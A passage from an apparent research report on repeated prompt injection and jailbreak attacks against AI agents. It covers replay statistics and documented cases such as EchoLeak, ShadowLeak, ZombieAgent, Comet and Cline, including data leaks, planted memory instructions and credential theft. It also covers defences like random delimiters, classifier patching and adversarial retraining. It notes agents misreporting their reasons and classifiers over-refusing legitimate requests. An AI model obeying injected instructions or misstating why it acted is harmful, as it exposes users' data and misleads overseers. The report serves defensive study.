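The last term is the attacker's gain from the first success. It is zero if every candidate is equally likely to work and grows as their chances become more unequal. The formula follows from an appendix by Monteuuis and colleagues, who show that the expected rate of *k* successes in a row is E[*p*ᵏ].

Suppose that 90% of candidate attacks each work 2% of the time and the other 10% each work 60% of the time. An untried candidate then works 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.8% of the time. The table shows how the attacker's expectations change with experience.

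| What has happened so far | Chance that the attack is one of the good ones | Chance that it works next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 7.8% |
| Worked once | 77% | 47% |
| Worked twice | 99% | 59% |
| Worked once, then failed once | 58% | 35% |

An attacker can therefore test how reliable an attack is by using it again. After two successes, the attacker almost certainly has one of the good attacks. Further tests add little, because even the good attacks work only 60% of the time. A failed replay doesn't show that the defender has fixed anything. After one success and one failure, the old attack is still more than four times as likely to work as a new one.

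The Arena's results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit an even more unequal mix of candidate attacks. If one candidate in 100 worked half the time and the rest never worked, new attempts would succeed 0.5% of the time and replays of successful attacks would succeed 50% of the time. This is only a rough description because participants did not choose candidates at random, but it shows how a low overall attack success rate can coexist with a high replay rate.

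Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a smoother version of the same idea. They describe the spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 shaped by two numbers, α and β. The expected rate starts at α / (α + β) and becomes (α + *k*) / (α + β + *n*) after *k* successes in *n* attempts. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which they used in a simulation, the expected rate rises from 9% to 26% if the first attempt succeeds, and to 37.5% if the second does too.

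In their model, *p* applies to a harmful request rather than to a fixed prompt, and each attempt uses a newly generated attack on that request. This suggests that a success is of some use even to an attacker who returns with a variant, because it reveals a request that the AI model is poorly defended against. Hughes and colleagues found that the requests hardest to jailbreak on one model were mostly the hardest on others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The differences between requests are therefore fairly stable, and an attacker can exploit them without repeating the same words.

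### Trying again after a failed replay

An attacker who can send a message once can usually send it several times. CAISI attempted attacks with five goals, such as running a malicious script or emailing a security code to a stranger, against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25 attempts.

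The rate reached only 80% after 25 attempts, so some of the attacks had little or no chance in the situations where the testers tried them. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, five attempts would have brought the rate to almost 99%. Repetition helps an attacker whose attack works sometimes, and a proven attack has already worked at least once. In the worked example, an attacker who sends a once-successful attack three more times has a 73% chance of at least one further success, compared with a 22% chance of success from trying three new candidates.

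Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger jailbreak on three small open-weight models. About half of all attempts worked, and 95% to 97% of the harmful requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts with the same prompt. These figures cover prompts whether or not they had worked before, so the rate for proven prompts would be at least as high.

The researchers mainly studied how well defences hold up against repeated attempts. One defence, SAGE, instructs the model to judge whether a request is harmful and then answer it in the same reply. The verdict is part of the model's random output, so it can change with each attempt. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, 12 requests had succeeded against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. When the researchers set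 the model's temperature to 0, the number of successful requests fell from 12 to 0 against SAGE, but only from 10 to 9 against the classifier.

A screen that always gives the same verdict on the same attack won't stop one that has already succeeded. Suppose attacks would work half the time on an agent with no screening. One screen blocks a random 90% of attempts, and another always blocks the same 90% of attacks. A new attack has a 5% chance of success against either screen. Once it has succeeded, its chance of working again is still 5% against the random screen but 50% against the fixed one, because the fixed screen always lets that attack through.

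The fixed screen is still better against an attacker who keeps trying. If the attacker sends each attack 100 times, 99% of the attacks will get past the random screen at least once, compared with 10% for the fixed one. But the few attacks that beat a fixed screen will keep getting past it until someone changes it.

### Defences that change from session to session

An operator can make exact replay harder, even without noticing an attack, by having the harness change the text around incoming messages each time. The model then reads the attacker's message in a different context from the one in which it worked.

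The best-studied version uses random delimiters. The harness puts a marker before and after any untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as information rather than instructions. An attacker who knows the marker can imitate it to make part of their message appear to be outside the untrusted section. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes choosing the marker at random for each request, so that even an attacker who knows how the defence works can't predict the next one.

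A wrong guess sometimes works anyway, which limits how much the defence can achieve. Suppose there are *n* possible markers, a correct guess always succeeds and a wrong one succeeds with probability *w*. The attacker's chance is then

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *w*.

If *w* is 5%, the attacker's chance is about 6% with 100 markers and 5.1% with 1,000. Adding markers soon stops helping, because the chance can't fall below *w*. So the designers used a search algorithm to find markers that attackers were less likely to get past.

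An attacker who guesses a delimiter wrong can still succeed because a language model does not check delimiters as strictly as ordinary software does. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that imitate the structure of trusted data and found that some worked even when their delimiters did not match the real ones. Removing everything that resembled a delimiter stopped the attacks but also removed web addresses and file paths that the agents needed.

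*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) measured how much changing the markers helps. The experimenters took two published attacks, replaced the harmful part with a harmless phrase, and ran each attack 100 times with static markers and 100 times with dynamically generated ones. The text of each attack was the same in every run, so the success rates are in effect replay rates. Dynamic markers cut the first attack's rate from 88% to 38% and the second's from 9% to 0%. On another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first attack's rate fell only from 45% to 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

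Operators could also reword the system prompt for each session. The differences between Han's set-ups suggest that the wording around an attack can greatly affect whether it works. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time under one wording in ten and 5% of the time under the others, and the attacker doesn't know which wording is in use. The first attempt has a 12.5% chance of success. A success makes it more likely that the wording in use is the vulnerable one, so a replay has a 53% chance of working if the operator keeps that wording. If the harness picks a new wording for every session, the chance stays at 12.5%.

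Rewording would not make the first attack less likely to succeed in this example. It would only stop the attacker from benefiting again from a lucky match between the attack and the wording. It would do little against an attack that works under almost any wording, and some Arena attacks seem to be of this kind. One participant's set of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models.

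## Does the defender notice the attack, and how long does a fix take?

Premise 5 is that the defender has changed nothing that matters by the time the attacker returns. In five documented cases from 2025 and 2026, vendors took between 39 days and about five months to fix a prompt injection after researchers reported it. An attacker who came back within a month of the report could have used the same attack again in every case. These vendors also had the advantage of having the attack explained to them, while the victim of a real attack usually has to discover it alone.

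### From an attack to a fix

A defender must complete six steps to turn an attack into lasting protection. The table lists the evidence each step needs and what an operator can lose by resetting the agent before saving its records.

| Step | Evidence needed | What an early reset can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something went wrong | An unexpected email, payment, file change or alert | Changes to the agent's own memory and files |
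| Find the input that caused it | A record of everything the agent read, with sources and times | The conversation and tool results |
| Rule out an ordinary mistake | The user's request, the suspect input and the agent's actions | The context needed for a fair rerun |
| Write a fix | The exact input and the permissions the agent had | The input, if no other copy exists |
| Test the fix | The working attack, variants of it and some ordinary tasks | The input and the agent's original settings |
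| Deploy the fix everywhere | A list of all copies and their versions | Nothing, if the operator keeps the list elsewhere |

In the earlier example, the small firm's operator notices on Tuesday that the assistant has emailed tax documents to a stranger. That email is in the sent folder, so a reset doesn't delete it. The attacker's message is probably still in the inbox, along with everything else the assistant read on Monday. The session record would show which message the assistant opened just before forwarding the documents. If the operator has already wiped that record, someone will have to search the inbox for instructions the attacker took care to hide.

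A safer order is to cut off the agent's access to email and other tools, copy its conversation, memory, files and tool log to storage it cannot write to, and then reset it. Cutting off access stops further harm as quickly as a reset does and preserves the evidence.

Finding hidden instructions in the inbox does not prove that they caused the leak, since agents sometimes send the wrong file to the wrong person without any attacker's help. The most direct test is to restore the saved session somewhere that emails can't leave, then run the agent repeatedly with and without the suspect message. One run of each isn't enough, because the same message can get different responses. If an attack works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* reruns all miss it is

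(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack works half the time, an operator who reruns it five times has only a 3% chance of never seeing it work. That chance rises to 44% for an attack that works 15% of the time, which is near the bottom of the range for replayed jailbreaks. The operator would need 19 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing that attack work at least once. An operator who tries the message once, sees nothing happen and blames a glitch may leave the agent open to the same attack.

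### What the user sees and what the logs contain

Most users judge an agent by its reply, and a subverted agent can complete the user's task and reply as usual. In most scenarios, the Arena's organisers counted an attack as successful only if it was hidden from the user in this way. Researchers have hidden attacks in commercial products too. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Miggo, in which a user asked Google's assistant about their schedule. The assistant gave a harmless answer but also wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups. Google has since fixed the flaw.

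An agent's own warnings can arrive too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the agent Manus told its owner about a malicious email only after running the code in it. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, in which the warning came after the agent had sent the user's files to the attacker. When the agent worked in the background, it gave no warning. A late warning is still useful against a second attack because it gives the owner a reason to investigate.

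The user's employer may have no more evidence of an attack than the user does. The security company Radware demonstrated two attacks on ChatGPT, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, in which the agent leaked data directly from OpenAI's servers. According to Radware (2026), the customer's devices and network equipment would have recorded none of ZombieAgent's activity. In such cases only the provider has the evidence, so the customer's investigation depends on the provider's logs.

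A tool log lists each tool the agent used, the input it gave the tool, the result and the time. In the Gemini case, such a log would show that the agent created a calendar event in a session where the user had only asked a question. A defender could see this mismatch however innocent the agent's reply was. An attack is harder to spot when it misuses the same tool that the user's task requires. An email assistant is supposed to send emails, so the only oddity in its log may be an unfamiliar address. If a log omits the text the tools returned, it also won't show what led the agent to act as it did.

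Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) recommends logging who requested each action, what the agent did and why. The logged reason is the least reliable of these, since it normally comes from the agent. In Radware's tests, ChatGPT came to treat the attacker's request in its reasoning as part of an urgent company task. Someone reading that explanation later might conclude that the agent had followed office procedure.

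The harm can also come long after the attack. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested emails that plant an instruction in an assistant's memory, where it stays dormant until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax. When an automated search refined the emails and the memory system had no defences, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5 mini. Planted instructions still worked after 100 harmless sessions. At one session a day, an investigator would need more than three months of logs to find the original email. Users also cannot inspect the contents of some types of memory.

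Failed attempts might alert a defender, but a careful attacker can make them elsewhere. Zenity Labs' researchers refined their attack on Perplexity's Comet using two accounts of their own, one as attacker and one as victim. They concluded that an attacker could then use the refined attack reliably against a real target in a single attempt. They call the refining process noisy and a good opportunity to catch attackers, but only Perplexity would have had that opportunity, because the target would have seen just one ordinary-looking calendar invitation.

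### Five cases with dates

EchoLeak, the earliest of the five cases, let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing its user. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Aim Labs, which found the attack, disclosed several versions of it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives the dates. Paganini's *ShadowLeak* and Radware's *ZombieAgent* reproduce the finders' timelines for the two attacks on ChatGPT.

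The fifth case is Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its makers used a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on the project's public page. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of how this agent became a security hole.

The replay window in the table runs from the researchers' report to the first fix.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Disclosed | Replay window | Did a variant work later? |
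|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | First attempt April 2025, complete by June | 11 June 2025 | About 3 to 5 months | Microsoft found related problems in May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | About 7 weeks | Yes, ZombieAgent |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 81 days | Not known |
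| Comet (Perplexity) | 22 October 2025 | 23 January 2026, second patch 11 February | 3 March 2026 | 93 days | Yes, until the second patch |
| Cline's report-sorting agent | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 39 days | No, Cline removed the agent |

EchoLeak's window is given as a range because it is unclear from the public account whether April's fix stopped the original attack. All the windows are minimums, since each attack already worked before anyone reported it. Cline's agent, for instance, had been exposed since 21 December, so its full window was 50 days.

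A replay within the window would not always have worked. The first version of ShadowLeak worked in about half its runs, and Radware's researchers sent OpenAI a more reliable version the day after their report. They reported a 100% success rate for an improved version of ZombieAgent.

An attacker who can produce a variant has more time before a fix shuts them out. SecurityWeek reported that Radware had confirmed OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak but still saw a large threat surface. Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported ZombieAgent, which got round a restriction OpenAI had introduced against earlier attacks. ZombieAgent worked for another 81 days after that report. On Comet, Zenity confirmed on 27 January that the original attack had stopped working, and on the same day reported a variant that could still reach the user's files. Perplexity's second patch came 112 days after the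 first report. After EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot had another serious flaw, SearchLeak, which Microsoft gave an official identifier in June 2026, according to The Next Web. SearchLeak required the user to click a link, so it was a new attack rather than a variant of EchoLeak.

These cases are not a random sample. Researchers may be more likely to publicise serious flaws and slow repairs, and a company might respond faster if it saw criminals using an attack than if it received a confidential report. But the times in the table start when the vendor receives a description of a working attack, so they leave out the time it would take to notice a real subversion.

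### A stranger reuses a researcher's attack

In the Cline case, a stranger used the attack while the researcher's report of the flaw was still unanswered. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the events. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, had tested it on a public copy of the project. On 28 January, 27 days after Khan's report and 12 days before the fix, the stranger posted a message on the real project that was modelled on Khan's tests.

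This is close to what premises 4 and 5 describe. The agent ran in a temporary environment, so it had no memory of earlier messages when the stranger's message arrived, as if it had been reset. The defender had received a full description of the attack and had changed nothing. The difference is that the stranger used somebody else's attack, which shows that a working attack can pass from one person to another before the defender acts.

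The stranger closed the report within five minutes and retitled it as a user error. The report later disappeared from the project's page. Bargury recovered its text from a public archive of activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, but could not recover all of the attacker's scripts. The investigation succeeded largely because an outside organisation had kept a copy that the attacker couldn't delete.

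Bargury concludes that the stranger used the agent to steal credentials for publishing Cline's software. When Cline removed the agent on 9 February, its staff also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one for its command-line tool. The management page they checked showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which installed an extra program on users' computers. The program was harmless, but the attacker could have installed a harmful one.

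Removing the agent did not fix the credential problem, and resetting it would not have either. Rizwan writes that Cline now checks that a cancelled credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. The equivalent check for a prompt injection is to send the original attack to the repaired agent several times, which requires a saved copy of the attack.

### Why the fixes took so long

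Much of the delay came before anyone began to write a fix. Khan followed up the report to Cline by email and direct message and got no reply. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan publishing the flaw on 9 February. Perplexity took 43 days to acknowledge the Comet report and say that it was working on a fix, then another 50 days to complete the fix. The company that handles security reports for OpenAI reproduced ZombieAgent within four days of receiving the report, but OpenAI took another 77 days to fix it. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the new kind of flaw to them.

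Companies can shorten such delays by putting someone in charge of the reports, so the long windows in these cases are weaker evidence about how fast a well-organised defender could move. Cline's 30 minutes are also a poor guide, because switching an agent off is much easier than making it safe while it keeps working. A small firm has the same option, since its operator could remove the email assistant's permission to forward attachments on Tuesday, without waiting for anyone to understand the attack.

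Flaws in ordinary software are also often quicker to find than to fix. The Comet case was partly an ordinary software flaw, because Perplexity's first fix used browser code to block the agent's access to local files, and the variant exploited a gap in that code. Zenity's researchers found the gap within four days in January 2026, and Perplexity took another 15 days to close it.

Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Zenity gave Perplexity 120. OpenAI and Cline fixed their flaws within 90 days, while Perplexity and Microsoft took longer. Researchers wait because criminals may not know about a flaw until someone publishes it. But an attacker who has already subverted an agent does know, so even a fix within 90 days can leave the attacker months to repeat the attack.

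### Updating every copy at once

A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it for all customers at once. Microsoft told Goldman that customers did not need to do anything about EchoLeak. Its notice about a 2026 flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, likewise says that Microsoft has fully dealt with the problem and that users don't need to act. One report can therefore protect every copy of the agent, including copies whose owners never learn of the attack.

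The drawback is that the customer depends on the provider. A firm that discovers an attack on a hosted assistant can restrict what the assistant may do, but it cannot repair the model or see whether the provider has. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025 without telling Radware, which had found the flaw. It acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved only on 3 September.

When people install software themselves, each user has to apply a fix after the developer publishes it. Cline replaced the unauthorised version of its command-line tool about eight hours after it appeared, but anyone who had installed that version still had to check the version number, update the tool and remove the extra program. Users didn't have to do anything about the agent that sorted problem reports, because Cline ran it centrally and could delete it.

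Suppose 10,000 people run their own copies of an assistant, and half of those with the old version update each week. Four weeks after the developer publishes a fix, 625 copies are still vulnerable. An attacker who wants to subvert one particular agent again cares less about that total than about whether the agent's owner has updated it. A reset doesn't help if it restores the old version from a saved image.

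Operators who build agents on a provider's model can also delay a fix. Many providers let operators stay on a particular version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. If the provider's fix is a newly trained model, an agent on the older version doesn't get it until the operator switches.

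## How well do retrained classifiers and models stop an attack that returns?

A provider that has seen an attack can retrain a classifier to recognise it, or retrain the agent's own model to ignore it. Either change remains after a reset, so it can protect an agent that remembers nothing. In published tests, retraining stopped most attacks that resembled those in the training data, but it was much less effective when people developed new attacks against the updated system.

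### Patching a classifier from a few examples

The simplest way to patch a classifier is to train it on the attack itself, but one example says little about how the attacker might vary the wording. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to get more from each example. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect at least one successful example of the attack.
2. Have a language model summarise how the attack works, then write many similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
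3. Retrain the classifier on the real attacks, the generated ones and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. Check how often the classifier now blocks harmless requests, and adjust the score at which it blocks.
5. Deploy the new version.

To test the procedure, the researchers built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies. They ran it on three chat models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. The defender saw a few successful examples of each strategy, then faced variants that either used the same strategy for a different harmful request or used an altered form of the strategy that the defender had not seen.

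The researchers compared five ways of using the examples. All five drew on the generated attacks as well as the real ones.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Further training on attacks and harmless requests | Best against both kinds of variant |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong against the same strategy, much weaker against altered forms |
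| Similarity score | A simple statistical model compares requests with known attacks | Also weakened markedly against altered forms |
| Examples for the classifier | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks with each request | Held up better against altered forms than text patterns |
| Added reminder | A model writes a reminder to append to each request | Gained little from the generated attacks |

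With one real example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold against the same strategies and more than 15-fold against the altered ones. Much of this reduction came from training on generated attacks. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the real examples alone, attacks using the same or altered strategies succeeded 12% of the time on average. Adding up to 1,000 generated attempts per strategy lowered the rate to about 1.3%.

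All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the researchers considered the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier had the smallest increase, but the researchers acknowledge that it probably benefited because the harmless requests came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as its training data. An email assistant reads invoices, newsletters and legal notices, so a classifier retrained this way might block more of its harmless material.

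Peng and colleagues also assume that someone will detect a successful attack afterwards, which is often the hardest part with agents. They warn that patching alone may not be enough when a single success does serious harm. Their warning is a good reason not to rely on patching to prevent a first subversion, but it matters less for a second, because the defender already has an example to learn from.

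### From a benchmark to deployed systems

Anthropic adopted the procedure for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant to stop people from using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It patches classifiers of a type introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Their developers write rules about what is harmful or permissible, and language models generate training examples from those rules. The developers can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

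Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had been paid or invited to break an earlier system. Anthropic divided the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because people wrote the later attacks and could change their methods over time. But they wrote those attacks before the retrained classifier existed, so nobody had adjusted an attack to get past it.

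Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deployment could add days, but the whole process would still be far faster than the fixes for the five documented prompt injections. Anthropic expects that it can often address a weakness in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that fixing a fundamental flaw exposed by an attack could take weeks or months.

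The patch also led the system to wrongly block 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic believes that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably reduce these errors.

The next generation of these classifiers needed a new design because retraining was not enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past the earlier system because it examined requests and replies separately. Its replacement reads each reply together with the request that produced it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The rate fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses the difference could be chance.

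The final version combined several classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity. When the researchers ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system. Most real requests are harmless, so much of the difference is probably fewer harmless requests flagged by mistake. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the reward programme had found such methods for an intermediate version, though this took automated tools and a great deal of effort.

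These systems mainly protect against jailbreaks. Screening for prompt injection is different because the request may be harmless in itself. For example, "Forward this document to the accountant" is dangerous only if it comes from the wrong person. The success of classifier patching against requests for weapons information is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it would protect the small firm's email assistant.

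### Retraining the agent's own model

A patched classifier protects the agent without changing it. Training the agent's model on attacks is the only form of defender-side learning that changes the model's weights, so the agent starts from a different state after the next reset. It still has no memory of the attack, but it may resist anyway, much as Claparède's amnesic patient withdrew her hand without remembering the pin that had pricked it.

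OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding successful injections. This attacker can test an attack in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before finalizing it. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage in finding weaknesses first.

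OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work. In December 2025 it released a model trained this way to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI can also imitate real attacks it observes and put them through the same process. If the firm's assistant ran on such a service, Monday's message could help to protect later copies, but only if OpenAI noticed it or somebody reported it. The account gives no success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

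In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) used automated searches to find thousands of attacks that made Gemini send private information to an attacker. For each attack, they produced an example response that ignored the injected instruction and carried out the user's request. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added further training by trial and error.

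They first tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, in settings with tools that the training had not covered. Then they ran the searches again, directly against Gemini 2.5. The table compares the results for the two models.

| Attacks | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed against Gemini 2.0 and reused | 92% | 18% |
| Developed against each model, best attack by email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
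| Developed against each model, best attack by calendar event | 100% | 94.6% |
| Developed against each model, average of six tests | 89% | 42% |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the six published pairs of results. They differ by 47 percentage points, which the researchers report as a reduction of about 47%. Some of the gain may come from Gemini 2.5 being a more capable model rather than from training on attacks. But greater capability can also help the attacker, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better.

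The calendar result is the most worrying. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and the best new attack on the calendar worked almost as often as before. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had stopped at the 18% result. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate on the calendar to 6.2%, so training was more useful combined with another defense than on its own.

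Training on attacks did not obviously make Gemini 2.5 Flash worse in ordinary use. The researchers report that it matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at its release. But a leaderboard score can fail to reflect specific problems, such as a new reluctance to act on legitimate instructions in an email.

### Replays, variants and new attacks

Saying that a provider has "fixed" an attack could mean that the update stops exact replays, that it also stops variants, or that it stops new attacks too. The evidence is strongest for exact replays, weaker for variants, and weakest for new attacks.

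Exact replays are the easiest to stop. Peng and colleagues' text-pattern method kept a pattern only if it matched the attack it was meant to block, so the same message could not get through again. A retrained classifier will usually recognise a message from its own training data, but this is not guaranteed. Anthropic tested the classifiers it was about to deploy against recorded attacks that had drawn substantial harmful detail from a model protected by an early version. They blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for its previous system.

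Google's 18% shows that old attacks can still work after a provider trains a model on many attacks, but not necessarily on the one that returns. The old attacks kept about a fifth of their success after the update. An attacker who returns to a reset agent therefore has some reason to try the old message, even after hearing that the provider has released a more resistant model.

Variants are harder to rule out, because the attacker can keep making them. Suppose the message that subverted the email assistant works half the time, and a patched classifier cuts the success rate of its variants 15-fold, to about 3.3%. If each variant has an independent chance, an attacker who sends 20 of them has about a 49% chance of at least one success, nearly the same as a single attempt without the patch. In practice the variants would probably be similar, so a classifier that blocked the first few would be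 more likely to block the rest. Twenty suspicious emails would also give the operator more chances to notice the attacker.

An updated model that resists old attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones developed against it. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the updated model, and the strongest worked 81% of the time.

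CAISI compared two versions of a model without isolating the effect of training on known attacks. Its testers were specialists, so an ordinary criminal might have done worse. But Google found the same pattern with automated searches, which need less human skill. In both cases, testing with old attacks made the updated model look far safer than it was against an attacker who searched for new ones.

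A patch that stops only replays and close variants removes the advantage of already having a working attack when an attacker returns after a reset, but the attacker can still search for a new one. There is some evidence that protection can extend further, since Anthropic reports that training a classifier on one category of jailbreak can help it block entirely different categories. The two classes of attack that defeated Anthropic's earlier classifiers show that this does not always happen.

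### Results for models released in 2026

Newer models are considerably harder to subvert than those tested by CAISI and Google. Their developers publish many of the relevant figures in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the results depended heavily on what the agent was doing. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

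By June, Anthropic had reported in a system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the card's figures for coding agents facing attacks that adapt to the model under test. These attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

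Claude Opus 5 improved on the Gray Swan result in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 alone. It fell to zero across 129 scenarios when Anthropic added one safeguard that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions.

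Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. It also applies only to products with both safeguards switched on. An operator who builds an agent on the same model without them would likely see a rate closer to the 3.7%.

These figures make it less likely that CAISI's 81% is typical of current agents. The models differ in other ways too, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training on earlier attacks. They also don't show how often an attack that has already beaten one of these models would work on it again. For Claude Opus 4.5, such attacks worked again far more often than its low overall rate suggested.

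Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 at resisting prompt injection and refusing malicious coding requests, but also refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, another Claude model answers instead, so a mistaken block inconveniences the user less than an outright refusal would.

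A classifier can block fewer requests because its operator permits more, rather than because it has become more accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than Fable's, partly because Anthropic now permits the analysis of source code. These classifiers are meant to detect dangerous uses of the model rather than prompt injection, but the operator of an email assistant has the same choice. They can reduce mistaken blocks by improving the classifier or by allowing more kinds of email, though allowing more may also let a returning attacker through.

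### Protecting the patch itself

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can corrupt the patching process by getting tampered examples into a classifier's training data. As a remedy, the researchers had a separate language model screen reported attacks before using them to generate more examples. It missed 10.3% of the tampered examples and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Cleaning the flagged examples worked poorly, deleting the entire text in 35% of cases and leaving traces of the tampering in 56%. Discarding a flagged example is therefore safer than cleaning it if the defender has others.

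Another remedy is to generate the training examples with a model that resists prompt injection. In one test, tampering had caused the patched classifier to block 98% of harmless questions about law, and generating the examples with a more resistant model reduced this to 0%. But the researchers tried only fixed, handwritten attacks, and they expect attackers who adapt to the defence could do much better.

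Because a patch may need only a few real examples, a person can inspect each one and check where it came from. Testing refusals separately for each subject would help reveal damage that an overall average hides. If a problem appears after deployment, the developer can restore the previous classifier. That version will let the original attack through again, so the developer should block the attack by some other means while preparing a new patch.

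## Can updated system prompts and shared attack records serve as memory?

A small firm cannot retrain the model behind its email assistant, but it can rewrite the system prompt and keep a record of the attack for a separate program to check. Both survive a full reset as long as the agent cannot write to them. The best evidence on rewriting prompts comes from the online game that Chen and Zheng studied. Players who changed their instructions after a breach more than halved the success rate of similar attacks, but over a third of exact replays still worked. Stored records did better on benchmarks, but under conditions that favoured the defender.

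### Rewriting the instructions after a breach

In the game, Tensor Trust, each player had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The player wrote an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. Other players attacked by submitting text, which the game placed between the two instructions. If the model replied with exactly "access granted", the attacker took part of the balance. The owner could then open a history showing the full text of the attack, the model's reply and the sum lost. The instructions served as a system prompt, and the model had no memory of earlier attacks, much like an agent after a full reset.

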